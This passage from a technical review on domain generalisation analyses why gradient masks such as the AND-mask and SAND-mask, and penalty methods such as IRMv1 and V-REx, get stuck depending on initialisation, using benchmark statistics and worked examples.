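If only the initial weights change between runs, while the data, batch order and hyperparameters stay fixed, then differences in the results come from those weights, apart from rounding errors. This is enough to show that the initial weights matter, but not that a dead zone is the reason. Ordinary neural network training also depends on the initial weights, and random networks differ in how strongly they respond to the shortcut inputs before any training. Those differences could affect the result even if no parameter ever got stuck.

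The effect of changing the initialisation scheme, for example by drawing the weights from a wider distribution, is harder to interpret. It changes where the run starts relative to the dead zones, but it also changes the size of the gradients and how fast each layer learns.

A sharper test would start a masked and an unmasked run from the same weights and give them the same batches. Comparing each parameter's averaged gradient with its masked gradient at the end of the masked run would help identify parameters in dead zones, where the averaged gradient is large but the masked gradient is zero. Switching the mask off at that point would show whether these parameters move, and whether moving them helps on OOD data. The number of seeds also matters, because a failure that affects 5% of runs has about a one in three chance of not appearing in 20 seeds.

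### Three networks behind each number

The benchmark tables also show, less obviously, how much masked runs differ. Shahtalebi and colleagues built their released code on DomainBed, and it repeats DomainBed's hyperparameter search in three independent trials. One network is selected per held-out environment in each trial, so each entry in the per-environment table is the mean of three accuracies, reported with an error. Two entries are 66.4 ± 27.1 and 33.3 ± 27.2.

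University of Edinburgh course notes warn that papers are sometimes unclear about what their error bars show. Here the formula matters. DomainBed takes the standard deviation with $n$ in the denominator, where the usual estimate has $n-1$, and divides it by $\sqrt{n}$. For three accuracies this gives

$$\mathrm{err}=\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\sqrt{\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}(a_i-\bar a)^2}.$$

With accuracies between 0 and 100%, the result cannot exceed 27.2. Both entries are at the maximum for their means, so the three accuracies behind each one are almost fully determined. The entry 66.4 ± 27.1 must come from two networks near 99.6% and one near 0%, and 33.3 ± 27.2 from one near 100% and two near 0%. Under the usual formula the accuracies would be less extreme, for example 94%, 94% and 12% for the first entry, but one network in three would still have failed badly.

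The design of Spirals may explain an accuracy of 0%, which is well below the 50% expected from guessing. If an environment's shortcut vector is $v$ for one class and $-v$ for the other, a linear rule with weights $w$ on these inputs computes $w\cdot v$ for the first class and $-w\cdot v$ for the second. In a held-out environment, the rule therefore classifies either every example correctly or every example incorrectly, depending on whether the weights fitted to other environments give $w\cdot v$ the correct sign.

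All three networks may have relied on the shortcut, and two may have scored well by chance, so 66.4 ± 27.1 doesn't show that two learned the spirals and one didn't. The test set that Parascandolo and colleagues designed avoids this problem because its shortcuts are random.

A network that scores near 0% may have learned to rely on the shortcut because the mask let the updates through. Or its random initial weights may already have responded to the shortcut, and the mask may have kept training from correcting them. Only the second case would support the claim about initialisation, and final accuracy can't distinguish the two.

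### Why the initial weights are not the only suspect

The three trials differ in much more than their initial weights. In the original DomainBed protocol, each trial also draws new hyperparameters and uses a new data split. *SWAD* (2021), a study of a different method on the same benchmarks, notes that DomainBed runs a separate hyperparameter search for every split. To save computation, *SWAD* instead reused the settings found on the first split for all the others, which also removed one difference between repetitions.

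Zhang and Zhang (2022) adapted the code for *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* from DomainBed. For ColoredMNIST, its learning rate varies over a factor of 100 and its batch size from 8 to 512. The learning rate affects how far momentum carries a parameter into a dead zone, and the batch size affects how often noise opens the mask. Two runs from identical weights could therefore reach different solutions because of their hyperparameters alone. Zhang (2023) reports in *NICO++* that test performance on existing benchmarks varies notably even with hyperparameters unrelated to the method under test.

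The same code computes each run's seed from the data set, the method's name, the held-out environment, the hyperparameter draw and the trial number. Because the seed depends on the method's name, two masks get different seeds even in the same trial, so a sweep of this kind never compares them from the same starting weights.

The dataset averages hide how much results vary between trials in single environments. Zhang and Zhang's code first averages each trial over all the held-out environments, then computes the error from the three averages. If one trial fails in one environment and another trial fails in a different one, their averages can be equal. The error on a dataset average can therefore be small even when individual networks score 0% in some environments.

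### How the SAND-mask weighs agreement

The name SAND stands for "smoothed AND". The AND-mask asks only whether enough gradient signs match, and then lets the update through in full or not at all. Shahtalebi and colleagues wanted the gradients to agree in size as well, so they gave each parameter a weight between 0 and 1. Let $s_j$ be the mean of the $d$ environments' gradient signs for parameter $j$, and let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance of the $d$ gradients divided by the square of their mean. The weight is

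$$m_j=\max\!\left(0,\ \tanh\frac{|s_j|-\tau}{\sigma_j^2}\right).$$

The function tanh is zero at zero and rises towards 1. When all signs match, $|s_j|=1$, and the weight depends only on the agreement threshold and the relative variance:

| Agreement threshold | $\sigma^2=0.05$ | $\sigma^2=0.25$ | $\sigma^2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau=0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| $\tau=0.5$ | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
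| $\tau=0.9$ | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| $\tau=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SAND-mask's formula does address one weakness of the AND-mask. The AND-mask lets gradients of 5 and 0.01 from two environments through in full, although the loss in the second environment barely depends on the parameter. The relative variance of these gradients is 0.99, so at $\tau=0.9$ the SAND-mask cuts the step to a tenth. Gradients of 5 and 4 have a relative variance of 0.01 and keep their full weight.

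The SAND-mask does not remove the AND-mask's dead zones. The AND-mask is zero when $|s_j|<\tau$. In that range the numerator in the SAND-mask is negative, so tanh is negative and the maximum with zero gives zero. At the same threshold, the SAND-mask therefore blocks every parameter that the AND-mask blocks. It also blocks the boundary case $|s_j|=\tau$, which the AND-mask lets through. At $\tau=1$ the AND-mask lets through only the boundary case, because $|s_j|$ cannot exceed 1, so the SAND-mask formula stops all learning. The AND-mask did best at this threshold in the original Spirals experiments.

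Any escape must therefore come from lowering the threshold, which helps only partly with the SAND-mask. With 16 environments whose gradients are equal in size, 13 positive and 3 negative, both masks block the update at $\tau=0.7$. At $\tau=0.5$ the AND-mask lets all of it through, while the SAND-mask gives it a weight of 0.08, because the three negative gradients make the relative variance large. Even at $\tau=0$ the SAND-mask's weight is only 0.38.

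With two environments, lowering the SAND-mask's threshold doesn't help, because two opposite signs have a mean of zero and the mask then gives a weight of zero at every threshold from 0 to 1. But the AND-mask at $\tau=0$ would be the same as ordinary training. Every ColoredMNIST run trains on two environments, since the dataset has three and the benchmark holds one out.

The smoother mask can also weaken the effect of momentum. In the two-parabola example with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, a run from 0 under the AND-mask coasts to about 2.1, near the minimum of the pooled loss. Under the SAND-mask at $\tau=0.9$, the weight falls as the run approaches the dead zone, reaching 0.10 at its edge, so the run enters slowly and stops at about 1.2. The result would differ with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and so largely cancels a small, constant weight.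 But Adam cannot cancel a weight of exactly zero, which is what creates the dead zone.

### The benchmark results

With model selection on the training environments, the SAND-mask scored 49.2 ± 5.4 on Spirals, and the older AND-mask scored 88.0 ± 2.9. The 39-point gap is about five times its standard error after correcting DomainBed's formula for the small sample.

The SAND-mask's score is close to what pure reliance on the shortcut would produce. If each held-out environment were a coin toss between 0% and 100%, the expected average over 16 environments would be 50%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points between trials. The reported error of 5.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 11.5. Three trials are too few to be sure, but the match suggests that most of the selected networks hadn't learned the spirals.

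Model selection is probably part of the reason. The SAND-mask needs a threshold below 1 to learn anything, but a low threshold lets more of the shortcut through. Settings that let the shortcut through soon reach perfect accuracy on the training environments, so selection based only on those environments gives no grounds for rejecting them. With the AND-mask at a high threshold, a network can hardly fit the training data except through the spirals, so good training accuracy is a more useful sign that it has learned them. The result is therefore evidence against using the SAND-mask when no OOD data is available, but it doesn't prove that no setting of the SAND-mask finds the spirals.

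The order was reversed on ColoredMNIST, where the SAND-mask averaged 62.3% and the AND-mask 58.6% with selection on the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the penalty method of Arjovsky and colleagues, is listed in the table at 67.7%, although Shahtalebi and colleagues present their own ColoredMNIST result as a significant improvement on the state of the art.

The comparison with IRM is also flawed, because the older methods' scores in the SAND-mask tables come from the published DomainBed results. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's released code, run with the seeds provided, draws different hyperparameters from those behind the published scores. The IRM and SAND-mask scores may therefore come from different hyperparameter draws. This is a reason for caution about the exact gap of 5.4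 points, but it hardly justifies a claim to the best result.

Little of the SAND-mask's advantage over the AND-mask in average accuracy came from the environment with reversed colour, the case that ColoredMNIST was built to test. The SAND-mask scored 31.6% there and the AND-mask 30.2%, a difference of 1.4 points out of the 11 that the SAND-mask gained over the three environments together. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing and the 75% expected from a rule that uses only the digit, so both networks relied mainly on colour.

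The remaining gain came from the two environments in which colour usually matches the label. The reported averages imply that the SAND-mask scored about 78% on these and the AND-mask about 73%. A network that used only the digit could not exceed 75%, apart from sampling error, so the SAND-mask networks must have made some use of colour. Selection on the test environment encourages this, since it favours settings that happen to use colour in the direction that raises accuracy there. An improvement in the average is therefore poor evidence of a more invariant network.

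A lack of weight decay may also have worked against both masks. Parascandolo and colleagues got their most robust Spirals results by adding an L1 or L2 penalty, but Zhang and Zhang's copy of DomainBed sets weight decay to zero for all ColoredMNIST runs. If the SAND-mask experiments kept that default, nothing would have removed the random responses to colour that blocked weights had at initialisation.

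### Gradient masks since then

Later work has mostly moved from random starts to pretrained language models, where conflicting gradients remain common. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compared gradients from different prompt templates (different wordings of the same task). In two Llama models, 56 to 62% of gradient signs conflicted throughout training. Averaging the templates' gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. The conflict was greatest in the first blocks and declined with depth. A strict sign mask would therefore block many updates in such a model throughout training, especially in the layers closest to the input.

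For a pretrained network, a blocked weight may be harmless or even useful. *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation* (2026) deliberately freezes weights. It identifies the neurons on which the different subject areas agree and applies a fixed binary mask that allows only those neurons to learn. All other weights keep their pretrained values throughout fine-tuning. The frozen region plays the same mathematical role as a dead zone, but its values come from earlier learning rather than random initialisation.

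*Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio* (Michalkiewicz, 2023) inverts the relative variance used in the SAND-mask and uses the resulting ratio, a gradient's squared mean to its variance, to guide dropout. Each dropout lasts one training step, so a parameter that misses one update can still receive the next.

Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared hard and smooth masks more directly. On ARB, a collection of advanced reasoning problems, OOD accuracy after fine-tuning on the matched problems from four subjects was 75.1% with plain averaging of the gradients, 77.3% with the AND-mask and 79.4% with their exponential mask. The hard mask thus achieved about half of the smooth mask's gain over plain averaging. The other two benchmarks showed nearly the same pattern. The gap between the two masks was 2.1 points on all three benchmarks, a surprising coincidence when accuracies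 vary by about half a point between seeds.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the SAND-mask, which scored 71.4% on ARB, against 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute part of its deficit relative to their own method to discrete thresholding, but the SAND-mask is continuous above its threshold. The comparison is also uneven, because only their method includes the matched problems. Plain averaging on the matched problems, with no mask, beat the SAND-mask by almost 4 points, which suggests that much of the difference came from the data.

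In these experiments, the standard deviation of the SAND-mask's OOD accuracy over three seeds was between 0.6 and 0.8 points on the four benchmarks. Unmasked fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small added matrices, had the same standard deviations. There was no sign of the all-or-nothing results seen on Spirals, although three seeds could easily miss a rare failure. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights, so their agreement is weak evidence about what happens from a random start.

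*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, which deals with carrying what one pretrained model has learned over to another, estimates the sign of each gradient component by a majority vote over examples. If each of $N$ examples has the right sign with probability $p>\tfrac12$, independently of the others, the vote is right with probability at least

$$1-\exp\!\big(-2N(p-\tfrac12)^2\big).$$

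For $p=0.6$ and 100 examples, the bound is 86%. As examples are added, a rule that requires unanimity becomes harder to satisfy, while a majority vote becomes more reliable. This is a good reason to expect less variation when different examples are chosen, but it guarantees nothing about a network whose random starting weights already favour a shortcut.

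## Why penalty methods fail from a random start

Gradient masks block updates on which the environments disagree. Penalty methods instead add a term to the loss that grows when a network behaves differently in different environments. Many penalty methods also have a stuck region, which lies around the networks whose output is close to zero for every input. This makes it easier to locate than a dead zone, and a network with small random weights often starts there.

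### From IRM to IRMv1

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits a network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R_e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the aim is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

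The constraint requires one classifier to be optimal in each training environment separately. In ColoredMNIST, a representation of the digit satisfies this constraint, but a representation of the colour does not, because the best weight on colour differs between the two training environments.

Enforcing the constraint exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment again each time $\Phi$ changes, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. The obvious candidate is the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, but this distance is discontinuous. As the representation's weight on a spurious input shrinks towards zero, the best classifier compensates with a weight that grows to infinity, and the distance drops only when the input is gone completely. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ has no such jump. A further problem is that doubling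 $\Phi$ and halving $w$ leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fixed $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ produce the network's whole output. The practical method, IRMv1, minimises

$$\sum_{e}\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The derivative shows whether multiplying all outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in environment $e$. If a network relies on colour, this derivative cannot be zero in both training environments, because outputs confident enough for the environment with 90% agreement are overconfident in the one with 80%. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is often in the thousands. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, still describes IRMv1 as the form researchers typically use.

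### Why zero output has no penalty

If $f(x)$ is the network's output and $\ell'$ the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, the quantity inside the square is

$$G_e=\mathbb{E}_e\big[f(x)\,\ell'(f(x),y)\big].$$

A network that outputs zero for every input has $G_e=0$ in every environment, since rescaling its output changes nothing. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the network's parameters is $2\lambda\sum_e G_e\nabla G_e$, which is also zero for this network. The penalty can never be negative, so zero output is one of its minima.

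Arjovsky and colleagues knew about this solution and expected the ordinary loss to rule it out. For linear models with squared loss, they described the models that satisfy the condition in one environment as an ellipsoid through the origin. The ellipsoids of different environments therefore always meet at zero, as well as at any useful solutions. They called the resulting objective "nonconvex, and therefore sensitive to initialization".

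Other penalties are also minimised when the model outputs zero. V-REx penalises the variance of the loss across environments, and under the logistic loss a zero output gives a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ in every environment, so the variance is zero. Spectral decoupling (SD) penalises large outputs directly. Zhang and colleagues plotted the penalties of IRMv1, V-REx and SD for a version of ColoredMNIST with two binary inputs, and all three were low around zero. They give this as the reason these methods do so badly from random starts.

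### A worked example with one feature

Suppose a feature $x$ and a label $y$ both take the values 1 and $-1$, and the feature matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. The model outputs $\theta x$. Its logistic loss is the same in all environments,

$$R(\theta)=\tfrac34\ln(1+e^{-\theta})+\tfrac14\ln(1+e^{\theta}),$$

and is lowest at $\theta=\ln3\approx1.10$, where the output expresses the correct odds of three to one. With $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the IRMv1 penalty for one environment is $\lambda\,\theta^2\big(\sigma(\theta)-\tfrac34\big)^2$.

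| $\theta$ | Loss | Penalty at $\lambda=1$ | Penalty at $\lambda=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.638 | 0.0022 | 2.2 |
| 0.52 | 0.597 | 0.0041 | 4.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.571 | 0.0023 | 2.3 |
| 1.10 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is zero at $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1.10$, and peaks at about $0.0041\lambda$ near $\theta=0.52$. At $\lambda=1000$ the peak is about 4.1, while the loss falls by only 0.13 between $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1.10$. Near zero, the loss has a slope of $-0.25$ and the penalty has a slope of about $\lambda\theta/8$, so the two cancel at about $\theta=2/\lambda$. At $\lambda=1000$, a run that starts at zero therefore stops near 0.002. A run that starts beyond the peak reaches 1.10, where the penalty and the slope of the loss are both zero. This useful solution is the same for every $\lambda$, but runs that start near zero don't reach it when $\lambda$ is large.

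Below $\lambda\approx16$ the trap disappears, and a run from zero reaches 1.10. This is why most users of these methods anneal the penalty, starting with a small $\lambda$ and raising it later. The ColoredMNIST experiments in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* kept $\lambda$ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 of 501 training steps, then raised it abruptly to a value between 100 and 1,000,000.

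The result depends on when $\lambda$ jumps. In the one-feature example with a learning rate of 0.001, $\theta$ needs about 3,000 steps at $\lambda=1$ to pass the peak. If $\lambda$ jumps to 1,000 after 2,000 steps, $\theta$ has reached only 0.38, and the penalty pushes it back to 0.002.

Waiting longer before raising $\lambda$ isn't always safer. For example, if the model sees only the colour in ColoredMNIST, ERM ends at $\theta\approx1.73$. The penalty there is above zero, but it has a local minimum near $\theta=1.64$ and a peak between that minimum and $\theta=0$. After the jump in $\lambda$, the model moves to about 1.64 and stays there, and only a second feature could let it escape. It classifies every image exactly as before, so it still fails in the reversed environment.

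At $\theta=0.002$ the one-feature model still has 75% accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the sign of its output. A real network would probably do worse, because its random initial weights also produce outputs unrelated to the label, and a useful component of a few thousandths is too small to override them.

The loss shows this failure more clearly than accuracy does. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty had a loss of 0.69, the same as a network that outputs zero, on all three classification tasks in both training and testing, with a reported error of 0.00. An augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the strength of the constraint during training, reduced the training losses to between 0.17 and 0.62, although the test loss on one of the two ColoredMNIST versions was still 0.69. The error of 0.00 is not evidence of successful training,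 because runs that all fail in the same way have no spread across seeds.

### Which features each method learns

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved several results about feature learning in a small two-layer convolutional network. Its filters start from small random values and are trained, while its output weights stay fixed. One part of each input contains an invariant direction, which disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, and a spurious direction, which disagrees with probability $\beta_e$ in environment $e$. The rest of the input is Gaussian noise. Learning a feature means that the filters grow along its direction.

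Their Theorem 4.1 covers ERM with two environments. It assumes plenty of data, suitable scales for the noise and the initial weights, and a linear activation function, which makes the whole network linear. The invariant and spurious features both predict the label better than chance, but the spurious one is more predictive on average. With high probability, the filters grow along both feature directions, but more along the spurious one at every step. An ERM network can therefore fail on shifted data and still contain the invariant feature, which fits earlier findings that retraining only the last layer on unbiased data can restore much of the OOD accuracy.

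Theorem 4.2 is about IRMv1 from a random start, with any number of environments. It assumes a wide network, high-dimensional inputs, weak noise, initial weights of a small scale $\sigma_0$, and a heavy penalty,

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sigma_0\,|\mathcal{E}|^{3/2}}.$$

With two environments and $\sigma_0=0.01$, for example, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 35. Under these conditions the penalty shrinks to nearly zero while growth along both feature directions stays negligible, so the network satisfies the penalty while learning almost nothing. The training time in the theorem is inversely proportional to $\lambda$, so a heavier penalty stops learning sooner. The theorem doesn't apply to the early phase of an annealed run, where $\lambda$ is small.

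Proposition 4.3 again assumes a linear activation, and starts from a network in which ERM has learned both features and converged. The next IRMv1 step strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one, as IRM is meant to do. The result covers only a single step, so it doesn't show what the network has learned by the end of training. Corollary 4.4 shows that if ERM has learned the spurious feature but hardly any of the invariant one, the next step instead weakens the invariant feature further.

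How far this last result carries over to ColoredMNIST depends on the colour weight. In a logistic model with one weight for the digit and one for colour, the penalty lowers a near-zero digit weight when the colour weight is 1, but raises it when the colour weight is 1.73, its best value on the pooled data. The penalty is therefore most clearly a risk when ERM training stops early, after the network has learned to use colour to some extent and the digit hardly at all.

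Chen and colleagues conclude that methods like IRMv1 rarely learn new features and mostly use those already learned through ERM. One of their comparisons suggests that IRMv1 can still improve the representation itself. On ColoredMNIST, it scored 59.8% when they froze the ERM features and trained only the classifier, and 67.3% when they trained all the weights. Other methods differed. For example, IGA, which penalises differences between the environments' gradients, scored 11 points higher with frozen features. The reliance of these methods on ERM features motivated Bonsai and FeAT, two procedures that build a richer set of features before the penalty is applied.

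### Random, ERM and correct starts on ColoredMNIST

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods on ColoredMNIST after 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs of ERM. For nearly all the methods, an epoch was a single update on the full data. From a random start, all nine failed at all five penalty weights. The table gives test accuracies for six of the methods, with standard deviations over ten runs. Fishr compares the variances of the environments' gradients, and CLOvE penalises predicted probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies.

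| Method | Random start | After ERM |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 ± 2.4 | 68.9 ± 1.1 |
| V-REx | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 69.3 ± 0.7 |
| Fishr | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
| SD | 49.8 ± 0.6 | 65.5 ± 1.1 |
| CLOvE | 43.9 ± 4.2 | 63.7 ± 2.5 |
| IGA | 51.8 ± 2.1 | 50.7 ± 4.2 |

An oracle network trained on images without the colour reached 72.1%, and ERM alone reached 27.3%. Five of the six methods gained 15 to 20 points from the ERM phase, and the sixth, IGA, gained nothing.

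The trap at zero output probably explains most of these failures, but not all nine. RSC and LfF, two of the methods outside the table, must have failed for some other reason, because neither relies on a penalty that vanishes at zero output. RSC hides the features with the largest gradients, and LfF gives some training examples more weight than others.

Zhang and colleagues chose the hyperparameters by their accuracy on the test environment. For IRMv1 from a random start, they took the best of 125 combinations of five penalty weights and 25 stopping times. For the ERM start, they also chose among five lengths of ERM training, giving 625 combinations. They acknowledge that this favours the ERM start. That advantage can hardly explain a gap of 15 points when the standard deviations are 1 to 2.5 points, especially as the random starts were also tuned this way and still came out near chance. But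 IRMv1 can reach 68.9% accuracy when tuned on test data, and someone without such data should expect less.

Too much ERM training also did damage, with drops of more than 20% in some cases, and the best amount differed between methods. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a bound that suggests one possible cause. If the training losses add up to at most $\delta$, and $L$ limits how fast the derivative in the penalty can change, then

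$$\left(\frac{\partial R_e}{\partial w}\right)^2\le 2L\delta$$

in every training environment. A network that fits its training data closely enough therefore has a small penalty whichever features it uses, and a large network can get there by memorising the examples. Memorisation was probably not the main problem on ColoredMNIST, though. In the original experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training, only slightly above the 85% that colour alone provides. The growing dominance of colour seems a likelier cause.

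In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues first trained a network on images without colour, so that it started at the correct solution. They then continued training on the coloured images with six of the methods, each at the largest penalty weight in its search range. The networks drifted away from the correct solution, and their test accuracy changed as they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the constraints may allow other, spurious solutions, or that the penalties may be too weak to enforce the constraints.

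The logistic model with a digit weight and a colour weight helps to compare the two explanations. Around the correct solution, the IRMv1 penalty is about 200 times steeper in one direction than in the other. In the flat direction both weights grow together, and the ordinary loss pushes the colour weight up. At $\lambda=1000$ the colour weight would settle at about 0.16, too low to overrule the digit. At $\lambda=100{,}000$, the largest value that Zhang and colleagues tried for IRMv1, it would settle at about 0.002, so in this model a weak penalty could not produce a visible loss of accuracy.

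A real network has far more freedom. The one in these experiments had several hundred thousand weights, while IRMv1 imposes only one condition per training environment, two in total. The network can change its predictions on many images and still satisfy both conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to prove that each additional environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible nonlinear solutions, but could not. A good initialisation is therefore not enough, because the penalty does not stop the network from moving away from it.

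### When the loss and the penalty conflict

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats the ordinary loss and the penalty as separate objectives whose gradients often conflict, so a step that lowers one raises the other. It reports such conflicts in several methods and at many penalty weights. In the one-feature example, the loss pulls $\theta$ towards 1.10 from any start below it. The penalty peaks at $\theta = 0.52$. It pushes $\theta$ down from starts below this value and up from starts above it, so the two conflict only when $\theta$ is below 0.52.

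When the loss and the penalty conflict, there may be no solution that minimises both. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other is at least as good on both and better on one. Minimising the loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, with $\lambda$ fixed, can miss some Pareto optimal solutions. Suppose three solutions have losses of 0, 6 and 10 and penalties of 10, 6 and 0. All three are Pareto optimal. Their totals are $10\lambda$, $6+6\lambda$ and 10, and the second is not the lowest for any value of $\lambda$. If the second solution is the invariant one, tuning $\lambda$ will not find it.

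The PAIR optimiser chooses new weights for the objectives at every step to move towards a preset balance between them. It still begins with a phase of ERM. The one-feature example shows why this helps. Between 0 and 0.52, no step lowers both the loss and the penalty, so an optimiser that required both to improve would not move.

Better optimisation also can't help when a wrong solution does better on the penalised objective than the invariant one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues give an example with two binary features. The invariant feature differs from the label 10% of the time, while the spurious feature differs from it 11% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. In this example, a solution that relies on the spurious feature has zero IRMv1 penalty and a lower loss than the invariant solution. They prove that adding the V-REx penalty removes such solutions in this family of problems.

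On ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 scored 67.3 ± 1.9 over ten runs. Combining it with V-REx at fixed weights gave 65.8 ± 2.9, and the best version of PAIR raised the combination to 69.2 ± 0.7. V-REx alone scored 68.6 ± 0.7, so most of PAIR's gain only brought the combination level with V-REx. In a version of the dataset where the digit predicts the label better than the colour does, IRMv1 scored 76.8 ± 3.2, V-REx 82.9 ± 1.3 and PAIR 83.7 ± 1.2. On Camelyon17, PAIR averaged 74.0%, against 64.2% for IRMv1 and 70.3% for ERM, but its standard deviation was still 7 points.

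The same paper shows how much the results depend on model selection. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also ran IRMv1 under the DomainBed rules and chose the settings by accuracy on the training environments. IRMv1 then scored 9.9% in the reversed environment of ColoredMNIST, the same as a network that relies on colour alone. Taking the penalties into account as well when choosing the settings raised this to 24.2%, still far below chance.

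### Work on the optimisation problem in 2025 and 2026

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) analyses what penalties do when a network makes little use of a feature. Its basic two-layer model multiplies the feature by the product $w\theta$ of two weights. The ordinary loss favours a useful feature through a second-order term, proportional to $w\theta$, while the IRMv1 penalty starts at fourth order, with $w^2\theta^2$. Very close to zero, the loss therefore outweighs the penalty and the feature starts to grow, but the penalty limits how far. This agrees with the one-feature run, which leaves zero but gets no further than 0.002.

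For IRM, Wang and colleagues also predict that a network's reliance on a feature need not decline steadily as $\lambda$ rises, and that it can drop sharply at large values. Their experiments with small networks showed this uneven decline. A coarse search over $\lambda$ could easily miss a good range that ends abruptly. But Wang and colleagues deliberately study only the states in which training can end, not how networks discover features, so their theory doesn't predict which of these states a random start will reach.

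Yoshida and Slavakis attribute IRMv1's weakness to training environments that are too similar, a problem that gets worse in very large networks. They replace the penalty with one that squares the derivative for each example before averaging, then either emphasise the environment with the largest penalty or add the variance between environments. They report better accuracy than other versions of IRM on simulated data and four image data sets.

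With noisy labels, however, this change could make the trap at zero worse. In the one-feature example, the ordinary penalty is zero at $\theta=1.10$ because the derivatives of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples cancel. Squaring the derivatives first prevents this, so the new penalty at $\theta=1.10$ is about $0.23\lambda$. The new penalty rises steadily as $\theta$ goes from 0 to 1.10, so only zero output has no penalty. At a large $\lambda$, even a run that started at 1.10 would move towards zero.

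The derivative is also hard to estimate from small batches. Squaring a noisy estimate makes the penalty too large on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiplied estimates from two separate batches. The product is right on average but can be negative in a single step. *RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems, says the IRMv1 penalty is known to be difficult to optimise and may work less well on noisy data. It describes a variant that fixes the classifier at 1 as easier to implement and more stable, although IRMv1 already fixes the classifier this way.

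Annealing is also still in use. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) trains a linear classifier on the internal representations of language models and includes IRM as a baseline. It estimates the penalty from the even-numbered and odd-numbered examples separately, starts with a penalty weight of 1, and resets the optimiser when it later raises the weight to the selected value. The reset matters with Adam because its step size depends on past gradients. Without the reset, a sudden large gradient after a long phase of small ones would make the steps grow to about six times the learning rate within a dozen updates, which could push the weights far from where the first phase had left them.

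A pretrained representation doesn't remove the need for annealing. A linear classifier on fixed features is the one-feature example with more inputs. If its weights start near zero, its output is near zero too, however good the features are. A heavy penalty from the first step can then keep the output there.

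## How ordinary training gets trapped: inactive units and separate basins

The result of training can depend on the initial parameters even without gradient masks or penalties. With the same data set and an ordinary loss, part of a network may never start to learn, and runs that do learn may reach solutions that behave very differently on new data.

### A unit that never learns

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, studied the simplest case, in which one unit learns to imitate another. With $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, the learning unit has weights $w$ and bias $b$, the target unit has $v$ and $b_v$, and the loss is

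$$F(w,b)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(w\cdot x+b)-\sigma(v\cdot x+b_v))^2\big].$$

Its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w F=\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(w\cdot x+b)-\sigma(v\cdot x+b_v))\;\sigma'(w\cdot x+b)\;x\big].$$

The factor $\sigma'$ is 1 where $w\cdot x+b$ is positive and 0 where it is negative. If $w\cdot x+b$ is negative for every input, the unit outputs zero on all the data, and a slight change in its weights leaves every output at zero. The gradient is therefore zero however large the error is, so training never changes the unit's weights.

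Theorem 3.1 shows how often this can happen. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the origin in $d$ dimensions, and every weight and the bias start at random values between $-1$ and 1. Then, with probability greater than $\tfrac12-\epsilon\sqrt d$, gradient descent never leaves its starting point. Since $w$ has a length of at most $\sqrt d$, $w\cdot x$ cannot exceed $\epsilon\sqrt d$. Any bias below $-\epsilon\sqrt d$ therefore keeps the unit inactive on all inputs, and such a bias has probability $(1-\epsilon\sqrt d)/2$. With 100 input dimensions and $\epsilon=0.01$, at least 45% of runs never move. Without a bias, gradient descent with infinitely small steps finds the target with probability 1 on the same inputs.

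The theorem applies only when the inputs are small compared with the bias. Practitioners usually scale inputs to a standard deviation of about 1. At that scale, a bias between $-1$ and 1 is unlikely to keep a unit with 100 inputs inactive on all the data.

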